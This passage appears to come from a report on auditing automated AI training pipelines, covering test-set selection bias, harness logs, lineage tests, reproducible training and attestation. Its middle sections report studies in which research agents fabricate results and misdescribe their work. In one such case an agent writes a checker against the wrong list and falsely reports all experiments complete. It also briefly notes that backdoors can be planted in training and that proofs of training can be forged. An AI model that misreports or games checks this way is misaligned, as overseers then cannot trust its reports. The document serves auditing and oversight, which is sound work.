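A sealed test set is a stronger safeguard. The company holds back 1,000 questions, lets the pipeline choose a winner without them, and then scores only the winner on them, once. If all 40 candidates have a true accuracy of 80%, the winner's expected score is 80% instead of 82.7%, though the standard error is still 1.26 points.

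Ryan combined both methods. Before the agent began its search, Ryan sealed all price data from 2022 onwards. After the search, Ryan registered two final configurations by commit hash, ten measures of success, nine simpler portfolios for comparison, and a prediction that growth would fall. The single run on the sealed data took place on 30 July 2026. The leading configuration's annual growth fell from 28.5% to 8.5%, below the 9.5% from holding all eight funds in equal amounts.

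Ryan estimates that weaker markets explain most of the fall, since adjusting for them gives an expected growth of 9.5%, so the whole fall shouldn't be attributed to a lucky choice among 200 configurations. The sealed period was also too short to measure the inflation from selection precisely, with a standard error of roughly 14 points.

Ryan's experience also shows two weaknesses of registration. The investment rule predicts a range for each fund's return, and 75% of actual returns should fall inside it. Over the sealed period 74.5% did, which passed the registered test. But the figure was 59.2% in 2022 and 84.2% afterwards, so two large errors cancelled out. Ryan found this only through an unregistered analysis. The project's repository is also private, so outsiders can't confirm that the registration came before the sealed run. A hash in a public log would have let them check.

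A sealed set works only once, because if candidate 17 does badly and the company tries candidate 31 on the same questions, it is choosing by test score again. The sealed questions can also share the training data's mistakes. If their answer key contains the same outdated refund rule, candidate 17's bad advice will be scored as correct.

### Counting test access and correcting the score

A company that needs to test often can put the test questions and answers on a separate server. The pipeline submits a model and gets back a score. The server logs each request and refuses any beyond a fixed limit.

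The count is only a rough guide to how much information the pipeline has gained about the test. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the pipeline can submit answers instead of a model. It could change one answer at a time, and each exact score would show whether the change was right. After 1,001 requests it would have the complete answer key. Returning only a pass or fail would slow this down. Counting doesn't work for public tests such as GPQA, because the pipeline can download them and use them without contacting the server.

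The company can also correct for the number of attempts. Suppose it wants evidence that the winner beats an older model whose accuracy is 80%. A single candidate that is no better than the old model has a 5% chance of scoring above 82.1%. With 40 such candidates and independent errors, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of attempts, which raises the required score to 83.8% for 40 candidates and 84.4% for 200. Ryan mentions a similar tool in finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which adjusts a measure of return relative to risk for a known number of trials.

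The Bonferroni correction is too strict when candidates make the same mistakes. With the result for each question, an auditor can estimate the inflation more directly:

1. draw 1,000 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats;
2. find the candidate with the best score on them;
3. subtract its score on the questions that the draw left out;
4. repeat this a few thousand times and average the differences.

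This method accounts for shared mistakes, and the data for all 40 candidates fits in 5 kilobytes. The method can't correct for candidates missing from the history. It will also underestimate the inflation if the pipeline used early test scores to design later candidates, because those candidates may already fit every question on the test, including the ones each draw leaves out.

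## Records written by the automated pipeline itself

Candidate 17's score of 71% can enter the selection history in two ways. The harness, which is the fixed software that runs the AI agent's commands and returns the results, can save the scoring program's output as the program produces it. Or the agent can read that output and later write "71%" in a report. An auditor should find out whether the harness or the agent recorded each entry, because agents often misdescribe their own work.

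### One score by two routes

Suppose the pipeline's agent scores candidate 17 early on Saturday. The harness logs the command, the hashes of the files it loads, the start and end times, and the output. On Sunday night the agent summarises the whole weekend. Saturday's output may have dropped out of its context by then, so it works from its notes and whichever files it opens again. The two records could compare like this, with invented values:

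| Agent's report | Harness's record | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 17 scored 71% | The scoring program printed 710 correct answers out of 1,000 | The number is real |
| The score comes from the strict scoring program | The command ran commit 41ab, the lenient program | The number belongs to a different test |
| The score is the average of three runs | One run | Two of the runs never happened |
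| The training data contain no test questions | No command opened both sets of files | The agent can't have checked |

The harness's record can also be misleading. If the agent wrote a scoring program that prints "71%" for any model, the harness will log that output accurately, and the auditor has to read the program to discover that the score is fixed. If the program sends work to another company's server, the harness may log only the request and the reply.

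Reports written by models sometimes describe work that never happened. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes ten language-model answers that included a false claim to have run a computation and got a result. The researchers searched for the typical wording of such claims, and experts then compared each answer with the code and output from the harness. Ten is a minimum, since the search would miss unusual wording.

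In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. In three of the runs, after software condensed the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from records outside the agent's session.

### What research systems release

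Outsiders often get neither kind of record. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) screened 125 publications on AI systems that do research and kept 35. One coder read 26 of these in full, covering 24 systems that run, and noted details such as each system's autonomy, the files its developers released and where people stepped in.

Developers had released code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), and for 16 (67%) they disclosed the number of attempts and how they selected the result. They had released random seeds or traces for only nine (38%). Seeds help someone repeat a run, but they don't show what happened the first time. The nine systems include ResearchAgent, whose developers released seeds but no traces, so fewer than nine have released traces.

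A second coder relabelled ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of entries for released files, but only 60% for selection. This coder read only abstracts, so Ding and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of how repeatable the labels are, not whether they are correct. The 38% figure is therefore more reliable than the 67% figure. Nobody tested whether the released code still runs, and some developers may have full traces that they don't publish.

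### How often agents misreport results

In 2025, the benchmark MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of inspected cases. Agents have improved a lot since then, but the problem remains.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, in which a single failed item was enough to fail a paper. Of the papers that failed, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent never did. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed.

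GPT-6 Astra was also the judge in this experiment, which is a reason to doubt its first place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. Claude passed 12 of them, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Like GPT-6 Astra, though, it rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so the ranking of developers seems more reliable than the pass rates.

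Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from these papers by hand. Of the 211 that were results rather than settings, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files, 47 came from the wrong experiment, run or measure, and six had no source. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers do appear in the agent's files but belong to a different experiment, run or measure. One agent reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another reported a ratio of 1.57 that appeared in its files only as a time in seconds.

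*Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories written by agents and found that 28 had at least one inconsistency with the accompanying paper. The issues included ten substantial differences between the described and actual methods, four invented hyperparameters, and one hard-coded result.

*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic detector of research misconduct and applies it to 300 agent runs. The detector flagged at least one violation in 299 of them. The list of violations includes exaggerated conclusions and faulty citations, and about 13% of the detector's findings in a separate test didn't match human annotations, so this result isn't a fabrication rate. The most common violation, with 1,541 of 3,964 findings, was misdescribing work that the agent had actually done. In one run, an agent repeated its model selection on 40 resamples of the data and reported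 that its chosen core models appeared in more than 90% of them. Only one model did, while two others appeared in 25 and 22 resamples, and the agent had added a fourth model after the test.

Lineage records therefore have to link each number to the run that produced it. An auditor who searches candidate 17's files for "71%" will find it, whichever scoring program produced it. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' data, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

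### Designs that narrow the gap

The most basic improvement is to log outside the agent's workspace. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a tool that adds a logger to an open-source harness without exposing it to the agent. It saves the full text input to each model call, every tool call and any changes to files. The input text is worth saving because small additions to it can change the agent's choices. In Hagar's experiment of 3,000 trials, a short note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations, although the search results stayed the same. A pipeline agent's notes from earlier sessions could similarly influence its choice of data. Hiding the logger doesn't protect the log, so the harness should also send entries to storage that the agent can't alter, such as an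 append-only log.

If a plan is committed before the experiments, an auditor can compare the finished work with it. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings each, but its launch script included only one of the settings. The model then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, using the launch script's list instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

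Instructions alone don't ensure good records. Lee and colleagues' instructions required files such as a timestamped plan and training logs for each seed, yet 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. A scheduler that releases GPUs only for registered runs could also require the plan.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each claim in a report its own record. The record for candidate 17's score would point to the hashed score file, as a model card with links does, but it would also give the exact field and value the agent used and the verdict of whoever checked the claim. The auditor could then list every claim whose value differs from its source. The paper describes this design but does not test it.

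*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tags each number in a draft with a line of the experiment log, and a program compares the two. Of 639 numbers in 15 papers, 627 matched. Another system, which lacked such tags, selected a program that scored 22.79 but reported a better score in its paper, 25.39, from a side experiment.

The comparison in ScientistOne allows a difference of 5%, which is too loose for choosing between candidates. It would accept a reported 71% when the log gives 68%. The system removes the tags from the finished paper, so a pipeline that copies this approach should save the tagged draft in the lineage record.

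For reports without tags, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that looks for the right source:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the reported number.
2. It compares the words around the number in the report with the label of each value.
3. It repeats the search with ten nearby wrong numbers.
4. It certifies the number if the best match scores at least 0.12 and beats all ten wrong numbers.

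If *C* is the set of words around the reported number and *E* is the set of words in the value's label and file path, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|)

The score's numerator counts shared words, and its denominator lowers the score of long labels that overlap with everything. An entropy of 0.8749 reported in one paper matched a file entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38. Another paper's result of 0.1000 occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program didn't certify the result.

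The program was right about 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest also had a proper source, so an auditor should treat a failure to certify a number as a reason to look further. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95% of the supported numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

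Better links don't necessarily make agents more accurate. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that specifies in advance which files each stage must produce. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of the harness's claims were wrong or impossible to verify, a lower share than for three other systems, mostly because fewer claims were impossible to verify.

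A single command that regenerates every reported number is a stronger test, because it doesn't depend on the agent's description. Fujimura required one that worked without further AI calls. A reviewing agent from another company ran the command for all five first drafts and reproduced the reported numbers each time. The reviewer's main criticisms were about interpretation. In one study, the research agent had written a rule in advance for judging its result against control tests with shuffled data. The controls produced changes as large as the real data did, but the draft's abstract reported the result without applying the rule. Because the plan was in the record, the reviewer could see the omission, and the research agent then withdrew the conclusion.

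*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (Kim, 2026) tested the effect of enforcing such checks. Sixteen copies of one agent each spent up to a week searching a database for materials that store methane. Eight had to pass checks that included reproducing their final result from saved files, and all eight did so. The other eight received the same scientific standards without enforcement, and only one reproduced its result. But 15 of the 16 chose the same faulty database entry, which lacked some of the material's ions and so appeared to have extra storage space. Similarly, a command could regenerate candidate 17's 71% score exactly even if the test's answer key contained the outdated refund rule.

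### What written reasoning adds

Command logs can show when an agent dropped a dataset without showing why. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that action logs leave out the reasoning that turns evidence into conclusions. Running the agent again won't reliably recover that reasoning, because the model may make different choices the second time. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, however, and the harness can save it.

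An agent's written reasoning can also show what it knew. In one of Siow and colleagues' cases, an agent recognised that it had never measured an efficiency figure in its draft and deleted the figure, but still concluded that its method was the most efficient of its kind. An auditor with only the final paper might have attributed that claim to ignorance.

However, a stated reason may not be the real one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' explanations didn't reflect how they reached their answers. The auditor should therefore check stated reasons against the harness's record. If the agent wrote that it dropped the dataset because the GPU ran out of memory, the log should contain a memory error from before 01:50.

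Records may also come to contain less of the agent's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A pipeline built on such models could record every command and still have no explanation for the important choices. The harness could ask the agent for a short reason at each major decision, but that reason would have the same weaknesses as the agent's other reports.

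### How much to keep

Full traces are long. The runs that Siow and colleagues studied had a median of 185 tool calls, and the longest had 2,816. If each of the 40 candidates took 185 calls, an auditor who spent a minute on each call would need about 123 hours. Automated checks can also fail because of the volume. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker ran out of time on 15 of the 135 submissions because the result files were so large, and 16 others exceeded the 10 gigabytes of storage available.

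A trace that records everything the agent reads will also contain customers' conversations and any password in a configuration file the agent opens. The harness can supply passwords only when a command runs, so they never enter the agent's context, and remove them from the output before saving it. For conversations, the trace can store a hash and a location instead of the text, so the company can still delete a customer's data.

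A more detailed record can make a false number look supported, because every extra log file adds values that the number could match by chance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered more than a thousand reported numbers so that they were wrong, and 88% still matched some value in the agent's files.

The company should still keep the full trace, since nobody knows in advance which command an auditor will need. It should also add a short index of claims, decisions and failed runs that points to the relevant lines. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) uses structured traces for a similar purpose. The harness should build as much of the index as it can. If the agent writes the rest, someone should check a sample of its entries against the trace and a sample of the trace against the index, because Claude Fable 5's tally of 41 experiments was also a kind of index.

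## Checking a record against the weights and the training

Suppose an intruder controlled the platform that trained candidate 17. The signature, the log entry and the harness's trace could all agree and still be false. To find out, an auditor needs evidence that the platform didn't write. There are four places to look:

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
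| Comparing models | Their weights, or the probabilities they give to text | Minutes to hours on one computer | It can miss a teacher or mistake another relative for the parent |
| Retraining | Data, code, settings and GPUs | As much as the part retrained | Honest reruns differ unless the company prepared for the check |
| Proof of training | A proof that the company produced from the run | Little for the checker, a lot for the company | The description of the data can still be false |
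| Trusted hardware | A signed report from the chip and the hash of the expected program | Usually a small slowdown | Someone may have extracted the chip's key |

### Testing claimed ancestry

Candidate 17's record names base model B as its parent. To test this, an auditor assumes the opposite, called the null hypothesis, and checks how badly the evidence fits that assumption. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the null hypothesis that two models' weights are independent, meaning that their training began from separate random weights.

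Their test relies on the order of a network's hidden units, the small calculating elements inside each layer. This order is arbitrary. A developer could swap units 3 and 7, along with their connections, without changing any of the model's answers. Models with separate random starts have no reason to have similar units in the same positions, whereas fine-tuning usually changes each unit only a little and leaves it in place. The auditor therefore:

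1. compares each unit in one layer of candidate 17 with each unit in the same layer of B;
2. pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible;
3. calculates how well the positions of the paired units agree.

The test statistic is

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

where *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference in position within a pair. If four units pair up as 1–1, 2–2, 3–4 and 4–3, then Σ*d*² is 2 and *r* is 0.8. Real layers have thousands of units, and for unrelated models *r* is close to 0. The auditor converts *r* to a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well by chance, and then combines the p-values from all layers.

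Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, even when one model had trained on another 750 billion tokens. The auditor sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a cut-off. At 0.05, about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs would look related by chance. A cut-off of one in a million would avoid nearly all of these and still catch the related pairs.

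Comparing the models' predictions worked less well. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of Amber, an independently trained model, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

Someone can defeat the exact test by shuffling a model's hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' second test undoes the shuffling by using two sets of connections that should move together. It gave values near zero for every related pair of models, but it has no mathematical guarantee on false alarms. Neither test is meant to detect whether a model learned from a teacher model, because a student with its own random starting weights counts as independent.

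Bin Adil and Aamir built a less demanding tool, which reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. They compared 15 public models with eight possible ancestors. The tool identified all 13 true parents and raised no false alarms in the other 107 comparisons. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%, so anyone who scans thousands of models should expect some.

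False alarms matter because they can become public accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7, and the figure is hard to interpret without that range, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool shows the range next to every score.

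The tool can also check the recipe for a merge. Take the merge of 0.6 of candidate 17 and 0.4 of candidate 31 again. If *y*, *x*<sub>17</sub> and *x*<sub>31</sub> are matching samples of the three models' weights, then

*y* − *x*<sub>31</sub> = 0.6(*x*<sub>17</sub> − *x*<sub>31</sub>)

The tool finds the share that fits best. For one public merge, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published shares.

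### Recovering a family tree

A tiny p-value would confirm that candidate 17 is related to B, but not that B is its direct parent. All 40 candidates are related to B and to each other, so the pipeline might have produced candidate 17 from candidate 12 instead.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* presents a way to find models' direct parents from the weights of a whole collection. Models one generation apart usually have the most similar weights, so a small distance between two models suggests a link. To infer which of the two is the parent, the method measures how many extreme values their weights contain, since these tend to become rarer during fine-tuning. It then picks the tree that best fits both measurements.

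In collections of 105 image models, the method got 94% of links right for fully fine-tuned models and at least 96% for models trained with LoRA adapters. On five versions of Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, treating version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings. The method assumes that each model has one parent, so merged models need a separate check.

An auditor who can't get the weights may still be able to see the probabilities that a model gives to text. A model gives higher probabilities to its training examples, and its children inherit some of this increase. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses this to score each possible parent. The method measures how much better or worse the child fits the examples from each fine-tuning task, and computes

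largest gain − max(second-largest gain, largest loss)

A child should differ from its true parent on only one task. If it gains 0.8 on that task and nothing elsewhere, the score is 0.8. Compared with its grandparent, it might gain 0.8 on one task and 0.5 on another, for a score of 0.3. Compared with a sibling, it might gain 0.8 on one task and lose 0.6 on another, for a score of 0.2.

This method chose the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples, compared with 17% or less for guessing. With other examples of the same kind, it was right 56% of the time. The method is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but not to overturn a signed record.

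A method from January 2026 combines weights with behaviour. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, construct a third model with the weights

*w*<sub>third</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>parent</sub> − *w*<sub>child</sub>

where *w*<sub>0</sub> stands for the weights from which the parent's own training started. If the claimed parent is the real one, the third model should account for whatever the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. The auditor gives all three models the same inputs, and a trained network turns each model's responses into a list of numbers. The score is the similarity between the parent's list and a combination of the other two.

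In one family of image classifiers, the scores clustered around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents and 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, and were mostly below 0.20 for unrelated models. In a family of Llama models, the method recognised 97% of related pairs and wrongly classed 2% of unrelated pairs as related. The method's proof assumes that unrelated models can't reproduce the pattern, so these measured error rates are a better guide to its reliability than the proof is.

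Distillation weakens this method too. Shang and colleagues copied a fine-tuned model's behaviour into a small network with a different structure. When the copy was 65% accurate, they detected the relationship in 76% of cases, which they call almost perfect even though they missed the other 24%. Detection fell to 36% when the copy was 49% accurate.

### Testing the order of the data

The weights also contain faint evidence of the order in which a model saw its training data, because language models remember recent examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this into a test. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of a particular training run. They rank the run's examples by position and by the probability that the model gives them, then calculate the correlation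 *r* between the two rankings. For *n* examples, the test statistic is

*t* = *r*√((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²))

If the developer shuffled the data and the null hypothesis is true, *t* follows a known distribution, which gives the p-value.

The correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With *r* = 0.01, a million examples give *t* = 10, which is overwhelming evidence. At the same correlation, the 16,000 support chats in candidate 17's second pass would give a *t* of only 1.3 and a p-value of about 0.1. If *r* were 0.05, those chats would give a *t* of 6.3, which would be conclusive.

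This test has already found what looks like an error in public documentation. According to its developers, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found that what it memorized fits the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10<sup>−60</sup>. A similar result for candidate 17 would support the recorded order, although it wouldn't reveal ten test questions hidden among the 64,000 examples.

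### Retraining and rounding

The most direct check is to retrain candidate 17 from its record, for at most $30, and compare hashes. With ordinary training software the hashes will almost certainly differ, because rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

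GPUs split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the number of GPUs and sometimes on which part finishes first. Training software may also time several versions of an operation and pick the fastest (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *CertiSum*). Different chips add further variation. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). The same random seed can also give different random numbers on different chips.

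Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a hash mismatch after retraining "proves nothing". This is true of ordinary training, because retraining from an accurate record produces a mismatch almost as often as retraining from a false one.

But they go too far when they call training inherently non-reproducible. When Rhyner and colleagues repeated a run on two GPUs, they got the same bits in each number format they tried. They also list a 2% overhead for repeatable runs with Megatron Core, a library for large-scale training, if the number and arrangement of GPUs stay the same.

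An auditor rarely has the same machines as the company, so results that don't depend on the hardware are more useful. Donaghy and colleagues produced such results for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on every chip, and it computes each random number from the seed and a position. The order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either. So anyone can replay a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the bits.

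Rhyner and colleagues put the method's running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training, which would raise the cost of candidate 17 from $30 to between $156 and $204.

CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' own system, gets rid of the rounding inside sums instead of fixing their order. If the computer in the example kept four digits, it would get 100.8 either way. CertiSum is for training with 4-bit numbers, which have only 15 possible values before scaling, so their products need few digits. If each product in a sum is a whole number *p*<sub>k</sub> times a common unit, a GPU that keeps 24 binary digits can add them in any order without rounding as long as

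Σ|*p*<sub>k</sub>| < 2<sup>24</sup>

The software checks an upper limit on this total that is quick to compute. If the check fails, it recalculates the result with a slower exact method. On the test data, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of results.

Training an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps with CertiSum gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips. CertiSum made each step 11.8% to 60.5% slower with larger inputs and up to 77.3% slower with smaller ones. The test was short, but the guarantee comes from the arithmetic, so it should hold for longer runs if the software has no bugs.

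A mismatch is therefore uninformative only if the company didn't make training reproducible in advance. If candidate 17 came from reproducible training, a mismatch would mean that an entry was wrong or missing, or that a chip had made an error. The auditor would still have to find out which, because a lost patch file and secret test questions would both cause a mismatch.

The auditor can compare a model that the company trained in the ordinary way with a group of reruns. This is a version of what Cesarano and Monperrus call bounded non-determinism. Suppose the auditor retrains candidate 17 from its record 19 times and measures how far the weights of all 20 models moved from B. If the record is true, the released model has a 1 in 20 chance of having moved furthest. If the auditor treats that outcome as an alarm, the false alarm rate is 5%. The reruns cost up to $570. The auditor would probably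 miss a handful of extra training examples, because their effect would be smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

### Checking single segments

Almost no auditor could afford to retrain a frontier model to check its record. But if the company saved checkpoints, the auditor can replay the training between two of them. Candidate 17 took 1,000 steps, so 20 evenly spaced checkpoints divide its run into 20 segments of 50 steps. The auditor loads a checkpoint, replays the next 50 steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Each segment costs up to $1.50 to replay. The company should log the hashes of all checkpoints before the auditor picks any segments, so that it can't prepare checkpoints only for the segments picked.

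If *f* of the *N* segments are false and the auditor checks *k* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *f*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With a single false segment, this comes to *k*/*N*. These figures assume reproducible training, so that any false segment the auditor checks will fail:

| Segments checked | Cost | Chance of detection, 1 false | Chance of detection, 5 false |
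|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.50 | 15% | 60% |
| 9 | $13.50 | 45% | 97% |
| 19 | $28.50 | 95% | 100% |

Random checks therefore work well against a company that invented much of its record, but badly against one that changed a single segment. A single changed segment can still matter, because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few training examples can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

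Donaghy and colleagues' solution for OPEN-1B is to have many volunteers each replay individual training steps. For a run of 1,000 steps, volunteers who picked steps independently at random would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of hitting one particular false step. Assigning the steps to avoid repeats would reduce that to 950. Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared, but that will be true only once people have replayed every step.

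### Proofs of training

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which applies segment checks to ordinary training. The company saves its checkpoints, data order and settings, and a checker replays some of the segments. The replayed weights won't match the recorded ones bit for bit, so the checker accepts a segment if the two end up within a fixed distance of each other. Jia and colleagues hoped that inventing a convincing series of checkpoints would take at least as much computation as training the model.

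Later researchers found ways to forge these proofs with less computation. The tolerance is an obvious weak point. If the checker accepts a gap of ε in each segment, a cheat can shift the weights by up to ε in each of candidate 17's 20 segments, for a total of up to about 20ε. The tolerance could also hide the effect of a few poisoned examples. Bit-for-bit replay avoids both problems because it allows no gap.

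A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the confidential inputs. The company first publishes a commitment to its data, such as a Merkle root. It then expresses each training step as a large set of equations and produces a proof that it knows values satisfying them all. Checking the proof takes far less time than repeating the calculation. If the cryptography is sound, a company without such values has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

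*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports such proofs for training LoRA adapters. With 2,048 tokens, proving one step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. The final proof for a whole run was 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check.

At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take five to nine hours, while candidate 17's entire run took 2 hours and 35 minutes. The proof could take much longer, because each of candidate 17's steps covers 64 examples, or about 21,000 tokens. If proving time grows in proportion, the proof would take two to four days. Candidate 17's run also changed all four billion weights, which should be much harder to prove than training an adapter.

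These estimates are rough because the paper's abstract doesn't give the model's size. Much of the paper's review of earlier work covers unrelated topics such as Wi-Fi sensing, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

To keep the proof's equations manageable, Akgül and colleagues use simplified arithmetic and approximate some functions. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2% to 3%. The proof also covers only the calculation on the committed data. It can't show that a file called "support-chats" contains customer conversations, or that the company didn't train other candidates and discard them.

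### Trusted hardware

Atlas relies on a processor that signs a report on the software it starts, and some GPUs can do the same. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The checker needs the report, the manufacturer's public key, and the hash of a training program that someone has read and approved. Checking the report takes moments and doesn't require access to the training data. In tests, Atlas caused a slowdown of less than 8%.

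A valid report shows that the approved program started, but the program may have bugs. Akgül and colleagues add that trusted hardware alone can't establish which data a company used. The signed record must therefore also include the hashes of the inputs, as it does in Atlas.

The auditor also has to trust the chip. Researchers have extracted signing keys from protected processors, in some cases by attaching equipment to the machine. A company that trains on its own GPUs has the physical access needed for that kind of attack.

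Large runs are harder to protect because they use thousands of GPUs. A single unprotected machine could send false gradients to the others, so the protection has to cover every machine and the connections between them. Cesarano and Monperrus write that hardware attestation doesn't yet exist at the scale of frontier training. Candidate 17 trained on 8 GPUs in one machine, which is much more realistic to protect.

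### Limiting trust to the training step

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the pipeline. The auditor reruns every step that should always give the same output and compares hashes, so that only the training itself needs other kinds of evidence. For candidate 17, the division could look like this:

| Step | Check |
|---|---|
| Drop chats with fewer than 4 messages | Rerun and compare hashes |
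| Drop chats that quality model Q scores below 0.7 | Apply the cut-off to Q's saved scores, then rerun Q on a sample |
| Put the 64,000 example IDs in order | Rerun with the same seed and code, and compare with hash 19fa |
| Train | Replay, proof or hardware report |
| Compress the weights to 4 bits | Rerun the same version of the tool and compare hashes |
| Score the model on the test | Rerun with software that always gives the same answers |
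| Choose the winner | Apply the registered rule to the saved scores |

Some of these steps can't be repeated exactly. Q is a neural network, so a rounding difference could move a chat's score from 0.70001 to 0.69999 and change the hash of the filtered data. If the pipeline saves Q's scores, the auditor can reproduce the filtering exactly from them and allow for small differences when rerunning Q.

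Test scores can vary for a similar reason, even if the model always picks its most likely next token. A server processes several questions at once, and the number of questions can change the order of the additions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that the number of questions doesn't affect the results. The company then got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model. Another team later cut the overhead of this method to about 34%, which is a small addition for a test of 1,000 questions.

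Training is still the best place for an attack, because an intruder could plant a backdoor there and every other step would pass. Cesarano and Monperrus treat training as the part that nobody can check exactly. But for a model that costs $30 to train, the company can make training reproducible and let the auditor replay all 1,000 training steps.

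## Experiments on whether records help auditors find faults

Even if an auditor replays all 1,000 of candidate 17's training steps and every hash matches, they still have to find the cause of the bad advice in the record. Researchers have tested whether records help with this search, usually by giving auditors the same AI-run research with and without its logs and code. Much of the AI-run research consisted of training small models, so the tests are fairly close to candidate 17's case.

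### Papers with and without their logs

Luo and colleagues showed that automated research systems choose winners by test score, then tested whether a language model could spot this fault and three others. For each fault, they collected 200 projects by the same two research systems, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged them from either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code. Its instructions named the fault and gave rules for detecting it.

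Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so guessing would score 50% here. The last two columns are for the auditor with logs and code:

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper, logs and code | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
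| Misleading measure of success | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Winner chosen by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30% |

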